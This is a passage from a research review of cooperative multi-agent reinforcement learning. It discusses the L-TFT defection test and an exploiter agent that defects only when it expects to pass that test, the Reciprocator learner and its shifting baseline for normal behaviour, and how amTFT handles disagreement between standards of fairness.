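L-TFT resamples the recent record many times and compares how well the two models fit each sample. The cutoff, q, is the share of samples in which the flexible model has to fit better. A lower q makes the test stricter. At 0.55, the flexible model has to fit better in only a little over half of the samples, compared with about 95% at 0.95. L-TFT also averages the result over several games to make it more stable.

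Clifton and Riché built an exploiter that runs the same test on its own moves and defects only when it expects to pass. It assumes that L-TFT uses the lenient cutoff. The table shows average payoffs over 4,000 rounds, with L-TFT's listed first. We added 3 to the original payoffs, so mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each player 1.

| L-TFT's cutoff | With another L-TFT using the same cutoff | With the exploiter |
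|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (strict) | 1.72, 1.80 | 2.09, 1.19 |
| 0.75 | 1.87, 1.90 | 1.79, 1.65 |
| 0.95 (lenient) | 1.89, 1.89 | 1.59, 2.02 |

Under the strict test, defecting lowered the exploiter's score, but two L-TFT players also cooperated less with each other, probably because of false alarms. Under the lenient test they cooperated more, but L-TFT scored about 0.4 points per round less against the exploiter than it would have with mutual cooperation. The exploiter scored 2.02, which is not measurably more than it would have earned by cooperating, given a standard error of up to 0.1.

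No single cutoff was best against every opponent. Clifton and Riché calculated what two designers would choose if each responded as well as possible to the other, and found that L-TFT's designer would use the lenient cutoff 88% of the time and the strict one 12%. An exploiter then can't be sure which cutoff it faces. Over longer runs, every pairing they tried settled into mutual cooperation.

A partner using L-TFT must know the agent's rewards and roughly how a cooperative agent would learn, so an honest agent that used an unfamiliar learning method might fail the test. In Coins, Clifton and Riché had to treat moves of nearly equal value as equivalent, because otherwise L-TFT could misclassify a choice between two equally short routes as defection.

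### Choosing the standard of cooperation

A detector also needs a baseline for normal behaviour, which an agent may be able to shift. In *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) designed a learner called a Reciprocator that compares the effect of each of the other agent's moves with the effect expected from that agent's usual policy. It keeps a running balance of how much each player has helped or harmed the other, and receives a bonus for responding in kind.

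Zhou and colleagues update the Reciprocator's expectations less often than after every game, and they use data from many earlier games. If the updates came after every game and used only the latest moves, an agent that began to cheat would soon make cheating look normal. Expectations based on habit have another weakness. In one run, a naive learner became so predictably cooperative that its cooperation no longer counted as help. The Reciprocator's bonus then shrank, and it began to exploit the learner. It cooperated again only after the learner started to defect more often.

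A fixed standard avoids that problem, but the two players' designers may choose different standards. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a game in which two players get nothing unless they choose the same option. One option gives them payoffs of 4 and 1, and the other gives them 2 each. A designer who wants the highest total would choose the first option, and one who wants equal payoffs would choose the second. In a version of Coins with a similar conflict, amTFT treated some moves that followed a different standard of fairness as defections and punished them.

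Stastny and colleagues reduced these mistakes by giving amTFT several acceptable standards. Before punishing an agent, amTFT checks whether the agent's behaviour fits another of these standards, and if so it may switch to that one. This made cooperation more reliable, but it also gave an advantage to agents that refuse to switch. For example, a flexible player that would earn 4 under its preferred standard gives way and earns 2 when the other player accepts only equal payoffs.
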